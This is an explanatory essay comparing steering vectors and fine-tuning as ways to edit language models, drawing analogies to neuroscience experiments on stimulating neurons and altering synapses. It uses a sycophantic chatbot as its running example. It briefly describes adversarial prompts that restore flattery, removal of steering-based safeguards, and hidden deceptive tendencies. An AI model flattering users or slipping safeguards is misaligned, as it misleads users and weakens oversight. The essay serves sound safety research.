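# Editing activations versus editing weights to control the behavior of language models

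## Activations and weights, and what it means to edit each

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability of each item in its vocabulary coming next. Developers can change a trained model's behavior by editing its weights, the stored numbers that determine how the network turns any input into an output. They can also leave the weights unchanged and edit its activations, the numbers the network computes for a particular input and then discards. The usual way to edit weights is fine-tuning, which trains the model further on new data. The usual way to edit activations is steering, which adds a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal state as it runs to push its behavior in a chosen direction.

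Suppose a chatbot is sycophantic: it agrees with users even when they are wrong. A user writes that 7 × 8 is 54, and the chatbot confirms it. One engineer could train the model further on a few thousand conversations in which an assistant politely corrects mistaken users. Another could find a direction in the activations that separates flattering answers from frank ones, and push the model toward frankness at every step of its computation. Either method may get the chatbot to answer 56 the next time, but the two resulting chatbots may behave differently on a medical question, fifty messages into a conversation, or with a user who is determined to hear agreement.

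### One token through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which take in text as tokens (words or pieces of words). The model first looks up each token in an embedding matrix, a stored table with one vector for each vocabulary item. That vector begins the token's residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its output (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2025). Models vary in size; the one in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), which follows the widely used LLaMA design, has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per token.

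Each layer adds to the stream twice. The first addition comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens. The layer multiplies each token's stream vector by three stored matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update token i, it scores that token's query qᵢ against the key kⱼ of every token up to and including i, using qᵢ · kⱼ / √d, where d is the length of the query and key vectors. Softmax turns the scores into positive proportions that sum to one. The layer averages the tokens' values in those proportions, multiplies the average by another stored matrix and adds the result to the stream. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", the vector at "it" draws heavily on "chicken" and "road", since the word could still refer to either. In practice, each layer runs many of these computations, called attention heads, in parallel.

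The second addition comes from the MLP (multi-layer perceptron, also called the feedforward block), which works on one token at a time. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write its output as a sum over neurons:

MLP(h) = Σ nᵤ wᵤ, with nᵤ = g(pᵤ · h)

Here h is the stream vector, pᵤ is a stored pattern, g is a simple nonlinear function and wᵤ is a stored output vector. The better h matches pᵤ, the more of wᵤ the MLP adds. The patterns and output vectors are weights, while the match nᵤ is an activation that varies from token to token.

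After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by an unembedding matrix to get one score for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax converts the scores to probabilities. The software picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again to get the next one.

Because every component only adds to the stream, the final stream vector is the token's embedding plus the outputs of all the attention and MLP blocks, 64 of them in a 32-layer model. A vector that an engineer adds joins this sum just as a layer's output does, and every later layer receives it as part of its input. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) points out that the shared stream also lets researchers speak of a direction in the model as a whole, even when they located it at one layer. Modern models rescale the stream before each block, so the effect of an added vector depends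 on its size relative to the stream.

### Weights, activations and the cache

The embedding table, the attention matrices, the MLP's patterns and output vectors, and the unembedding matrix are all weights. They are stored in a file, and ordinary use of the model doesn't change them. For example, the weights stay the same when a user corrects the chatbot's arithmetic.

Everything else in the previous paragraphs is an activation: stream vectors, queries, keys, values and neuron outputs. The proportions in the attention step are also activations, although the literature confusingly calls them "attention weights". The network computes activations afresh for each input, and they do not exist between runs.

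Activations are momentary, with a partial exception for the keys and values used in attention. Attention only looks backward, so the keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows. Instead of recomputing them for each new token, the software keeps them in memory for the length of the conversation, in the key-value cache. If an engineer steers the model for one sentence and then stops, the cached keys and values from the later layers of that sentence still carry the effect, and the model uses them when writing the next sentence. The steered words also remain in the text. Both traces disappear when the conversation ends.

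Neuroscience has a similar division. The pattern of firing neurons changes from one moment to the next, while the strengths of synapses, the connections between neurons, change more slowly and store much of what an animal has learned. Making neurons fire with a current or a flash of light resembles an activation edit, and altering the connections resembles a weight edit. But firing can itself change synapses, so stimulating a brain may have a lasting effect on its connections, whereas running a deployed language model doesn't change its weights.

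### What each edit changes

Let h be the stream vector at some layer. Steering replaces h with h + αv at each token, where v is the steering vector and α sets its strength. Fine-tuning replaces a weight matrix W with W + ΔW, so that for an input x the layer computes Wx + ΔWx. The term αv is the same for every input, whereas ΔWx depends on x and may be large when a user states a false belief and close to zero when the user asks for a recipe. However, a steering vector's effect on the answer still varies with the input, because later layers process the vector together with everything else in the stream.

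The edits also differ in size. A steering vector for a stream of 4,096 numbers has 4,096 numbers, while a single square weight matrix acting on that stream has almost 17 million. Full fine-tuning can change every weight in every layer, although LoRA (low-rank adaptation) restricts the change to a small low-rank matrix added to each chosen weight matrix. Fine-tuning changes are saved in the weight file. A steering vector is kept outside that file, in the software that runs the model, so anyone who copies only the weights gets the original sycophantic chatbot.

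Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, compare the weights to a landscape of possible behaviors and the activations to the path a model takes across it on a given run. In this analogy, fine-tuning reshapes the landscape and steering deflects the path. The analogy conveys the scope and duration of each edit well, but it is less helpful on robustness because it gives no reason to expect either change to hold when someone tries to counteract it.

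### Three tests and a cost

An edit generalizes if the intended change also appears on inputs unlike those used to make it. Researchers build the edit from one set of prompts, count how often the behavior occurs on another set, and compare the result with the unedited model. For the chatbot, the engineers might build the edit from multiple-choice questions in which a user states a political opinion, then test it on open conversations in which a user shows off a flawed proof. The result depends heavily on how much the two sets differ. New questions in the old format are an easy test because an edit can pass by changing little more than which letter the model picks.

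To test whether an edit's effect persists, researchers can score a long answer piece by piece and see whether the effect fades or builds up. They can also clear the context and ask again to see whether the effect appears in a new conversation. To see whether it survives further training, they can fine-tune the edited model on something unrelated, such as medical questions, and then repeat the original sycophancy test. For a steering vector, the new-conversation test reveals little about the model, because the result depends only on whether the operator's software adds the vector again.

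An adversarial prompt is written to make a model break its intended rules. A user who wants flattery might claim to be a professor of mathematics, or ask for a play in which a kindly tutor agrees with everything. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of such prompts that bring the unwanted behavior back. Testing a fixed list of known attacks gives only a lower bound on the danger, because a determined attacker will look for new prompts that work against the edited model. The test also assumes that the attacker can only write text. Someone who controls the software can delete the steering vector, and someone who has the weights can retrain them.

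These scores mean little without a measure of how much general ability the model loses. A chatbot that answers "I disagree" to everything has a perfect sycophancy score but is useless. A steering vector with too large an α makes text incoherent, and heavy fine-tuning can erase skills the model had before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Almost any edit changes behavior more when applied more strongly, so a fair comparison has to hold the loss of general ability equal. Researchers can do this by trying each edit at several strengths, plotting the change in behavior against the drop on a general benchmark, and comparing the two edits at the same drop. The benchmark is often MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects. In their review of earlier results, Ostermann and colleagues put the MMLU loss from one widely used steering method at 2 to 4 percent. They consider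 this small, but a fine-tune that changed behavior as much with a loss of half a percent would be better, so comparing the two methods also requires the MMLU loss from a fine-tune with the same effect on behavior.

### From a forum exchange to a set of criteria

In May 2023, researchers openly disputed whether to add vectors to a model's activations or to its weights. Some had posted experiments on an AI alignment forum (alignment means making AI systems behave as intended) in which they added vectors to the residual stream of GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from OpenAI. When they added a vector for "Love" minus "Hate", the model continued a prompt beginning "I hate you because" with compliments. The work later became *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023). Readers pointed out that Ilharco and colleagues had already done something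 that looked similar with weights. Their method, task arithmetic, subtracts a model's weights before fine-tuning from its weights afterwards and treats the difference as a vector to add or subtract.

Defenders of editing activations argued that an activation vector takes only a few runs of the model on a few short prompts, while a weight vector requires fine-tuning, with many passes over a lot of data. Their more speculative argument was that fine-tuning on pleasant answers might teach a model only to produce pleasant words in the training situations, while a well-chosen activation vector could act on whatever inside the model drives the behavior. One commenter added that in future systems the consequences of a model's reasoning might be far removed from anything visible in its weights.

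One reply in favor of weights was that a deceptive tendency may be inactive on most inputs, where it would leave no trace in the activations but could still show in the weights. That is a fair answer, but both points about hidden reasoning are about where to look for it, and are little help in deciding which edit works better. The leader of the steering work conceded that weight vectors have a more useful advantage: if training a model to be honest fails, one might train a copy to be dishonest and subtract the resulting change in weights from the original model. A more sceptical participant thought the distinction mattered little, since an idea that works on activations usually works on weights too, and asked whether anyone had tested the difference. Another wanted a direct comparison on a task such as reducing toxic text, but nobody in the exchange had one.

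The paper by Turner and colleagues includes a table that sorts earlier methods by what the vector acts on and how researchers obtain it. The table has no entry for activation vectors taken from the differences that fine-tuning makes, or for weight vectors taken from pairs of contrasting prompts, so part of the dispute rested on comparing methods that differed in both respects. In 2025, Wu, Arora and colleagues wrote in *AXBENCH* that there was still no benchmark for comparing steering proposals, and set out to build one. A year later, Ostermann and colleagues found that comparisons of steering with fine-tuning remained limited.

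In a paper published at the ACL conference on computational linguistics in July 2026, Ostermann and colleagues propose eight criteria for judging any method of adapting a model. On each criterion, they rate a method + if the literature commonly demonstrates the quality, − if it regularly reports a limitation or drawback, and 0 if the evidence is mixed or thin. In the table, RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which fine-tunes a model on people's preferences between answers. The steering column covers vectors computed from differences between contrasting prompts.

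| Criterion | Prompting | Full fine-tuning and RLHF | LoRA | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability: stable results on similar inputs | 0 | + | + | + |
| Generalization: effect in settings absent from training | 0 | + | + | 0 |
| Specificity: little spillover into other behavior | 0 | − | 0 | + |
| Compute efficiency | + | − | + | + |
| Data efficiency | + | − | 0 | + |
| Composability: several adaptations combine cleanly | + | − | + | 0 |
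| Usability | + | − | − | 0 |
| Reversibility | + | − | + | + |

This comparison is conceptual. Ostermann and colleagues ran no experiments for it. They drew the ratings from earlier studies with different models and tasks, and they call them "indicative rather than definitive". Some ratings have weaker support than others. For example, full fine-tuning gets a plus for generalization because modern models gain broad abilities from their whole course of post-training, which is weak evidence about how a small fine-tune against sycophancy would generalize. The criteria also leave out resistance to adversarial prompts, and Ostermann and colleagues say that steering alone does not guarantee robustness or long-term stability.

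The ratings cover persistence only through its opposite, reversibility, and they do not separate weight edits from activation edits on that measure. LoRA changes what the weights compute but still gets a plus, because an operator can store the added matrices separately and remove them. Full fine-tuning is also easy to undo for anyone who kept a copy of the original weights. Whether easy removal is an advantage depends on who might remove the edit. It helps a company trying out a franker chatbot, but it is a weakness if the edit is a safeguard that the model's next user would prefer to remove.

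## What neuroscience learned by stimulating neurons and by changing synapses

Neuroscientists can change an animal's behavior by making neurons fire or by altering the synapses between them. A group centered at Duke University has done both in a mouse circuit that affects how the animal responds to repeated stress. The circuit runs from the infralimbic cortex, part of the prefrontal cortex, to the medial dorsal thalamus, a relay deeper in the brain. In the tail-suspension test, an experimenter hangs a mouse upside down by its tail and measures how long it stays still instead of struggling. Mice stay still longer when they repeat the test. They don't move any less in an open box just before the repeat test, so the change is a response to the stressful situation, not general sluggishness.

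The group first used light, as Ransey, Thomas and colleagues describe in *Long-term editing of brain circuits using an engineered electrical synapse* (2026). Recordings had shown that the test synchronizes activity in the two regions, with slow waves in the cortex, at 2 to 7 cycles a second, lining up with faster waves in the thalamus. The researchers reproduced this coupling with optogenetics, which puts a light-sensitive protein into chosen neurons so that a flash of light makes them fire. In the closed-loop version, the equipment tracked the cortical waves and timed light pulses in the thalamus to match them, and the mice adapted less to the repeated stress. In the open-loop version, the pulses followed a pattern unrelated to cortical activity, and the effect did not appear.

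In May 2026 the group reported a similar result without using light. Ransey and colleagues built an artificial electrical synapse, called LinCx (long-term integration of circuits using connexins), between the cortical and thalamic neurons. Ten mice received the two halves of the synapse, one in each region. Sixteen control mice received the same half in both regions, so no working connection could form. The control mice stayed still for longer on the second day of tail suspension, while the edited mice showed no significant change. The groups did not differ significantly in how far they moved in an open box. Because the groups were small and the light and the synapse were tested in separate experiments, the results don't show which method has the larger effect.

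Both of the edits that worked made the thalamus follow the cortex. An electrical synapse passes current when the voltages of the two cells differ, so the current into a thalamic neuron depends on the cortical neuron's activity. In this respect the synapse resembles the input-dependent ΔWx of a weight edit, while open-loop light resembles the fixed αv of a steering vector. Closed-loop light is still an activation edit, yet it had the same kind of effect as the synapse. In this circuit, whether the edit depended on ongoing activity mattered more than whether it acted on activity or on connections. A steering vector added at full strength to every token is an open-loop edit, but activation edits can also be made to depend on ongoing activity.

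### How LinCx works

An electrical synapse is a channel that joins two touching cells and lets charged particles flow directly between them. Each cell contributes half of the channel, a ring of six proteins called connexins, which docks with the other cell's half. Most connexins will dock with copies of themselves, so a researcher who put one of them into cortical neurons would connect those neurons to each other as well as to the thalamus. Ransey and colleagues needed two connexins that would dock with each other, but not with copies of themselves or with the connexins already in a mammal's brain.

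The researchers started from two connexins of the white perch, a fish. To measure docking, they had one batch of cultured human cells make a connexin with a green tag and another batch make one with a red tag. When cells dock, they take in pieces of each other's channels, so the share of cells that end up with both colors indicates how well the two connexins fit. The researchers tried around 70 single mutations in each protein. Several stopped a connexin from docking with itself, but no single mutation gave a complete pair that also avoided docking with connexin 36, the main connexin of mammalian neurons.

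The researchers then used computer simulations to identify four charged positions on the docking surface. They made all four negative on one protein and three of them positive on the other, so that identical halves repel and opposite halves attract. (A version with four positive charges did not reach the cell's surface properly.) With the final pair, about 36 percent of the cells that had taken up a tagged connexin carried both colors. When each half was paired with itself or with either of the two main connexins of the mammalian brain, the figure was between 0.9 and 1.7 percent.

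To install the synapse in a mouse, the researchers injected the cortex with a virus carrying the gene for one half of the synapse, and three weeks later injected the thalamus with a virus carrying the gene for the other half. They checked the connection in separate animals by flashing light on the cortex and recording in the thalamus. Over nine days, the thalamic response grew in nine mice with both halves and hardly changed in six controls. The difference was barely significant on a one-sided test, so it is weaker evidence than the behavioral result.

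Ransey and colleagues tried LinCx in a second circuit, within the prefrontal cortex, where excitatory neurons drive fast-firing inhibitory neurons that in turn quiet them. Recording from three edited and three control mice, they counted the pairs of neurons whose firing was linked at a delay of one to four milliseconds. In the control mice, 312 of 2,801 pairs were linked (11 percent), compared with 468 of 2,815 in the edited mice (17 percent). These pairs came from only six animals, and pairs from the same brain are not independent, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent pairs would be. In another 15 mice, the edited animals showed a stronger preference for social contact than the controls. The measured effects were larger for behavior than for individual cells. Ransey and colleagues suggest that small changes in coupling may grow as they pass through the brain, but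 they have not yet tested this.

The method has several limitations. It works only between cells that touch. The channels are always present, and Ransey and colleagues expect them to alter ordinary chemical synapses nearby, which may account for part of the change in behavior. One of the halves docked with itself in frog eggs, but not in mammalian cells. The new proteins might also combine with a mouse's own connexin 36 to form mixed channels that dock differently. The current depends on the cells' voltage and firing rate, so the same synapse may have a different effect in another circuit.

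Researchers had rewired simpler animals in this way before. Rabinowitch, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues (2014), in *Rewiring neural circuits by the insertion of ectopic electrical synapses*, put a mouse connexin into chosen neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has no connexins of its own. In one experiment, they joined a taste neuron that responds to rising salt to one that responds to falling salt. Afterwards both neurons responded to either change, and the worms became worse at finding salt. In another, they joined a smell neuron to a neuron it normally inhibits. The activity of the two neurons then rose and fell together, and the worms lost their attraction to an almond-like odor. When only the smell neurons had the connexin, the worms were still somewhat impaired, possibly because the left and right smell neurons had connected to each other. LinCx's selective docking is meant to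 prevent such stray connections.

Hawk, Wisdom and colleagues (2021), in *A genetically encoded tool for reconstituting synthetic modulatory neurotransmission*, built a chemical counterpart from a signaling molecule and its receptor, both taken from the freshwater animal *Hydra*. It can link cells that don't touch, though less reliably. In a dish, about a third of the receiving cells clearly responded. Hawk and colleagues say that optogenetics controls particular neurons, while an artificial synapse controls the relationship between them.

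### Weakening and strengthening the synapses behind a memory

Stimulating neurons and changing synapses can both alter behavior, but researchers disagree about what each one reveals, most sharply about memory. The standard view is that an animal stores a memory by strengthening some synapses and weakening others. The lasting forms of these changes are called long-term potentiation (LTP) and long-term depression (LTD).

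*Engineering a memory with LTD and LTP* (Nabavi, Fox and colleagues, 2014) tested this view in rats. A rat that hears a tone just before a shock normally learns to fear the tone. In place of the tone, the researchers used light to stimulate the nerve fibers that carry sound signals into the amygdala, a region essential for learned fear. After they paired this light with shocks, the light alone frightened the rats, which stopped pressing a lever they had learned to press for a reward. The researchers then delivered 900 light pulses to the same fibers at one per second, which produces LTD. A day later, the rats no longer showed fear. Bursts of pulses at 100 per second, which produce LTP, brought the fear back by the following day. Repeating both treatments in the same 12 rats had the same effects.

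In control experiments, five untrained rats received the LTP pattern and showed no fear afterwards, so strengthening the synapses on this pathway is not enough to make a memory. The pairing with the shock must have added something, perhaps by strengthening only the inputs to neurons that the shock also activated. LTP also failed to restore fear that the researchers had removed by extinction, in which an animal repeatedly receives the signal without a shock. Two animals can therefore both show no fear because of different changes in the brain, only one of which LTP can reverse.

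A later mouse study, *Synaptic plasticity-dependent competition rule influences memory formation*, reproduced the main result. Weakening the synapses a day after training reduced the mice's fear of the tone for up to 14 days but did not affect their fear of the place where they had received the shocks. LTP again restored the lost response.

Another approach is to remove the physical traces of strengthening. Many synapses sit on dendritic spines, small bumps on a neuron's branches that grow when a synapse becomes stronger. Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues (2015), in *Labelling and optical erasure of synaptic memory traces in the motor cortex*, designed a protein that collects in recently strengthened spines and makes them shrink under light. They trained mice to stay on a rotating rod, then shone light on the motor cortex, and the mice lost the skill. *The Role of Rac GTPase in Dendritic Spine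 Morphogenesis and Memory*, a review, reports that the light disrupted the skill immediately after training or one day later, but not after two days. This suggests that the spines labeled by the second day were mostly unrelated to the training. According to the University of Tokyo's *Labeling and erasing synaptic memory traces in the brain*, the relevant spines were concentrated in 10 to 20 percent of the neurons in the cortex.

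*Neuronal Activity at Synapse Resolution* notes that the mice still performed a different task they had learned earlier, so the light had not simply damaged their movement. The review also notes that researchers cannot restore a spine after disrupting it, which makes this result harder to interpret than the one from rats. Nabavi and colleagues could bring the fear back, which showed that some of the memory had survived. When a mouse falls off the rod after its spines have shrunk, the skill may be gone, or it may still be stored where the mouse can no longer access it.

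### Recalling a memory without strengthened synapses

Researchers in Susumu Tonegawa's laboratory at MIT tried to separate these two possibilities in 2015. They gave mice shocks in a particular box and genetically labeled the hippocampal neurons active at the time so that those neurons would later respond to light. Neurons that help store a memory are called engram cells. Right after training, some of the mice received anisomycin, a drug that blocks protein synthesis and so prevents synapses from strengthening for the long term. These mice had amnesia. When they were returned to the box the next day, they froze in fear much less than untreated mice. The synapses on their engram cells were no stronger than those on neighboring cells.

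The researchers then put the mice in a different box and shone light on the engram cells. The amnesic mice froze as much as the others did. A day later, in the original box without light, the amnesic mice again showed little fear. Activating the cells had restored freezing while the light was on but had not reversed the amnesia.

The laboratory concluded that the memory lies in the pattern of connections between cells, and that strong synapses mainly let ordinary cues, such as the sight of the box, reach the cells. In support of this, engram cells in one part of the hippocampus still connected to engram cells in the next part more often than expected by chance, even in mice that had received the drug. *What is memory?*, a discussion of the engram by several researchers, explains the rat experiments in the same way. Weak but working connections could preserve the pattern after LTD, and LTP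 could then make it usable again. This would also explain why LTP had no effect in untrained rats, which had no pattern to recover.

Critics have raised objections, some stronger than others. *Can Forgetting Be Due to Changes in Engram Cell Plasticity?* asks how the mice could have labeled their engram cells if the drug had stopped protein production, since the label is itself a protein. *Synaptic Ensemble Underlying the Selection and Consolidation of Neuronal Circuits during Learning* gives a good answer, which is that the dose was moderate, enough to prevent strengthening but not labeling. The MIT researchers also counted similar numbers of labeled cells with and without the drug.

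The critics' other argument, which is harder to dismiss, is that animals in other experiments recovered from this kind of amnesia after a reminder, such as a cue from the training, or even after a second dose of the drug just before the test. A second dose should not strengthen synapses, so weak synapses may not be why the animals failed to recall the memory. But this objection concerns the cause of the amnesia, and both sides accept that the information survived the drug.

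*Engram cell vulnerability in neurodegeneration*, a recent review, warns that stimulating engram cells with light also changes how excitable the surrounding neurons are, so the engram cells may not account for all of the improvement in memory. In the MIT experiments, though, mice did not freeze under the light when the labeled cells were part of the memory of a box where nothing bad had happened, so general excitation of the hippocampus can't explain the fear by itself.

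Later work has made the distinction between activating cells and repairing their synapses more useful. *Silent memory engrams as the basis for retrograde amnesia* (Roy, Muralidhar and colleagues, 2018) calls engrams "silent" when light can still activate them in an amnesic animal. *An "Engram-Centric" Approach to Transient Global Amnesia (TGA) and Other Acute-Onset Amnesias* describes how silent engram cells grew more spines and became active again when researchers raised the level of an enzyme called PAK1. Ordinary forgetting may involve a milder form of this silencing. In *Natural forgetting reversibly modulates engram expression*, mice that had forgotten an object after two weeks had fewer and smaller spines on the relevant cells than mice that still remembered at 24 hours.

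*Optogenetics*, a review of the technique in Alzheimer's research, describes how Roy, Arons and colleagues tried both treatments in mice bred to develop an early form of Alzheimer's disease. Shining light on the engram cells retrieved a memory that the mice could not otherwise recall. When the researchers used light to produce LTP in the cells' inputs, the cells regained their dendritic spines and the mice regained their long-term memory. The first treatment acted on the engram cells directly, while the second repaired the path by which the rest of the brain reaches them. A safeguard or therapy that has to work without an operator present needs the second kind of repair.

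Activating neurons may sometimes have a lasting effect too. In *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development*, researchers labeled the engram cells of 17-day-old mice, which normally forget experiences from that age. Shining light on those cells at 63 days made the mice freeze, and the researchers report that they could also reinstate the memory permanently.

### What brief silencing can get wrong

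Silencing a brain region can make a behavior disappear even when that region doesn't produce the behavior. *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) reports examples of this. The researchers taught rats to press a lever twice with a gap of 700 milliseconds. Each rat develops its own precise sequence of paw movements for the task, and earlier work had shown that rats keep this skill after permanent damage to the motor cortex. Yet when the researchers injected a small amount of a silencing drug into the motor cortex of five rats, performance collapsed. Stimulating the region with light also disrupted the skill, even though the same light caused no visible movement in a resting rat. One rat that failed the task under the drug later lost part of its motor cortex to surgery, and it performed normally when tested ten days after the operation.

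Experiments on zebra finches gave the same result. A brain region called Nif sends signals to HVC, which the bird needs to sing its learned song. Finches with permanent damage to Nif sang normally when they resumed singing two days later. But when Otchy and colleagues briefly silenced Nif with a drug, the birds' songs became as variable and unstructured as the babbling of young finches.

Earlier experiments hadn't shown what happens in the first two days after the damage, because birds recovering from surgery don't usually sing then. So the researchers implanted electrodes in advance and used an electric current to destroy Nif on one side while the birds were awake and moving freely. The current destroyed most of Nif in four of 11 birds. Activity in HVC dropped at once and then recovered over several hours. The birds began singing again after about an hour. Some of their first songs were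 badly degraded, but by the second day they sang as before.

HVC had been able to produce the song all along, but the sudden loss of its usual input disrupted its activity. In a computer model, Otchy and colleagues showed that neurons could restore the song just by adjusting their own sensitivity until they fired at their normal rate. Practice can't explain the recovery, because the rats and most of the birds had none before the test.

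Other neuroscientists mostly accepted the finding but differed on how much it should worry them. Giulio Tononi told The Scientist (*Complications of Brain Manipulations*) that one could have suspected such effects at a distance, but nobody had shown them so explicitly. Reardon's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* (2015) reported that Karl Deisseroth, a pioneer of optogenetics, was not surprised. He argued that the brain works on several time scales, so any single manipulation may reveal only part of how it works. This is a reasonable defense of optogenetics, but it also implies that a behavioral change after brief silencing does not by itself locate a function. In *The promise and perils of causal circuit manipulations*, Wolff and Ölveczky (2018) make the same point about any system whose functions are spread over a large network.

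Strong stimulation can also drive neurons into states they would not reach by themselves. When Ransey and colleagues flashed light on the infralimbic cortex, they recorded responses there that they called "supraphysiological", meaning outside the brain's normal range. Behavior that follows such a pulse shows what the circuit can do under unusual input, which may differ from what it does normally. The later layers of a transformer are in a position like HVC's. They learned to work with the residual streams that occurred in training, and a large steering vector can make those streams very different. If the model then fails at a task, the steered direction may still be unrelated to that task.

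### Stimulation that leaves a lasting change

Doctors treat some Parkinson's patients with deep brain stimulation, in which an implanted electrode delivers electrical pulses. The pulses relieve symptoms, but the relief fades soon after they stop. Similarly, an activation edit to a language model lasts about as long as someone keeps applying it.

In *Refining deep brain stimulation to emulate optogenetic treatment of synaptic pathology*, Creed, Pascoli and Lüscher (2015) tried to make the effect last. Repeated cocaine strengthens certain synapses in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward, and mice react more strongly to each new dose (sensitization). Researchers could already reverse the synaptic change with optogenetics, but that requires adding a gene to the brain, which makes it hard to use in people. Creed and colleagues looked for electrical pulses that would do the same.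 They combined low-frequency stimulation with a drug that blocks certain dopamine receptors. According to NCCR Synapsy, a Swiss research network, the combination activated glutamate receptors that help to undo cocaine's changes.

The sensitization disappeared and did not return after the stimulation ended. According to Technology Networks, it was still suppressed when the mice were treated a week before the test dose of cocaine. As in ordinary deep brain stimulation, the electrode directly changed only neural activity, but Creed and colleagues chose the pulses and the drug for their effect on synapses, and the synaptic changes lasted. Lüscher (2015) argues for designing other treatments this way, by first finding an optogenetic protocol that repairs a circuit and then imitating it with an electrode.

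A one-week result in mice is far from a cure for addiction in people, but the approach has also had some success in a mouse model of Parkinson's disease. AAAS's *Circuit approach could improve deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* reports that Spix and colleagues used optogenetics and machine learning to design stimulation that acts on specific circuits, and that its benefits were long-lasting. The method works with commonly used implants.

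### Where the comparison with a transformer fails

Creed's treatment works because activity in a brain can change synapses. Nabavi and colleagues sent the same light into the same fibers throughout, and the timing of the pulses alone determined whether they tested the memory, weakened the synapses or strengthened them. Steering a deployed language model, in any pattern, leaves its weights unchanged. Making the effect permanent takes a separate step, such as training the model on its own steered outputs. We therefore can't infer how long steering lasts in a model from evidence that the effects of a burst of stimulation can last for a week in a mouse.

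Because its weights are fixed, a model also does not recover from damage on its own. The finches recovered their song because neurons in HVC could adjust to the loss of Nif. If an engineer removes an attention head, the later layers keep the same weights, and any damage remains until someone retrains the model. Silencing the head for every token produces the same outputs as deleting it from the weight file, so the difference that Otchy and colleagues found between brief silencing and permanent damage has no counterpart in a model. Adding a LoRA matrix to one layer also leaves the weights in every other layer unchanged, whereas LinCx may gradually alter the chemical synapses around it.

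Edits to a brain are approximate. A virus reaches some of the intended cells and misses others, an injected drug spreads, and most of Otchy's attempts to destroy Nif with a current left too much of it intact. In a transformer, by contrast, an engineer can add a known vector to a known layer at a chosen token and then read every activation that follows. But even an engineer who knows all 4,096 numbers in a steering vector may be unable to predict how 20 later layers will process them.

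Researchers also can't return an animal to an earlier state. To find out whether LTP alone would cause fear, Nabavi and colleagues needed new rats that had never received a shock, and no one could restore the spines of Hayashi-Takagi's mice to try a different edit. Neuroscientists therefore compare groups of different animals, often ten or fewer to a group, and individual differences can hide a real effect or suggest a false one. A language model is a file, so researchers can apply a steering vector to one copy and fine-tune another, test both and the original on the same thousand prompts, and start again from the original if either edit goes wrong. They can also have someone attack each copy with adversarial prompts. The animal experiments provide no evidence about such attacks, because none of the mice, rats or finches faced an opponent trying to undo the edit.

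## How an activation edit works

To steer the sycophantic chatbot toward frankness, an engineer needs a vector, a place in the network to add it, and a strength. A common way to get the vector is contrastive activation addition (CAA), which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues introduced in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023). CAA uses hundreds of pairs of prompts, so the quirks of any one pair mostly average out. The "Love" minus "Hate" vector in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* came from a single pair.

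Both prompts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question. One ends with the letter of the frank answer and the other with the letter of the flattering answer. The engineer runs the model on each prompt and records the residual stream at the answer letter, at one chosen layer. If h(xᵢ⁺) is the recording for the frank prompt in pair i and h(xᵢ⁻) the recording for the flattering one, the steering vector is the average difference over all N pairs:

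v = (1/N) Σ [h(xᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ⁻)]

The two prompts differ by a single token, so subtracting their activations cancels most of what the model computed about the question itself. Panickssery and colleagues found that activations always separate by whether the last token is an "A" or a "B", so the frank answer should be A in some pairs and B in others. Otherwise the vector will partly encode the difference between the two letters. The calculation takes less than five minutes on one GPU because it requires only forward passes and no training.

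Suppose the residual stream had just two numbers per token. On an arithmetic question, the stream is (5, 1) after the frank letter and (1, −2) after the flattering one, a difference of (4, 3). On a political question, the values are (0, 8) and (−2, 3), a difference of (2, 5). The average of the two differences is v = (3, 4). A user then types something new, and at some token of the reply the stream is h = (3, −1). At a strength of α = 1, the edit gives

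h' = h + αv = (3, −1) + (3, 4) = (6, 3)

At α = 0.5 it gives (4.5, 1), and a negative α pushes toward flattery.

Panickssery and colleagues add the vector at every token after the user's prompt. They suspect that a smaller, better-chosen set of tokens would allow a stronger push before the quality of the text drops. An engineer can record the vector at one token and add it at another, and *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) gives the two positions separate symbols. A big enough push in any direction will change a model's answers, so the paper also uses random vectors of the same length as a control, to check that v does something they don't.

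### Edits that depend on the input

CAA is an open-loop edit, but other activation edits depend on the activation's current value. Several of them use the unit vector v̂ = v/5 = (0.6, 0.8) and the projection v̂ · h, which measures how far the activation h already extends in that direction. The projection of (3, −1) is 1, and the projection of another token's stream, (1, 3), is 3. The table applies each edit to both tokens.

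| Edit | Formula | (3, −1) becomes | (1, 3) becomes | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a vector, α = 1 | h + αv | (6, 3) | (4, 7) | Contrasting prompts and a strength |
| Projecting the direction out | h − (v̂ · h)v̂ | (2.4, −1.8) | (−0.8, 0.6) | A direction |
| Clamping a feature to c = 5 | h + (c − f)v̂ | (5.4, 2.2) | (2.2, 4.6) | A trained sparse autoencoder |
| Capping, with a minimum of τ = 2 | h + max(τ − v̂ · h, 0)v̂ | (3.6, −0.2) | (1, 3) | A direction and its normal range |
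| Trained rank-one edit, a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) | h + (a · h)b | (3, 2) | (1, 4) | Training examples and gradient descent |

Projecting a direction out sets the activation's component along that direction to zero, so later layers no longer get information from it about whether the model was tending toward frankness or flattery. There is no strength to choose, because the size of the change depends on how strongly the direction was present.

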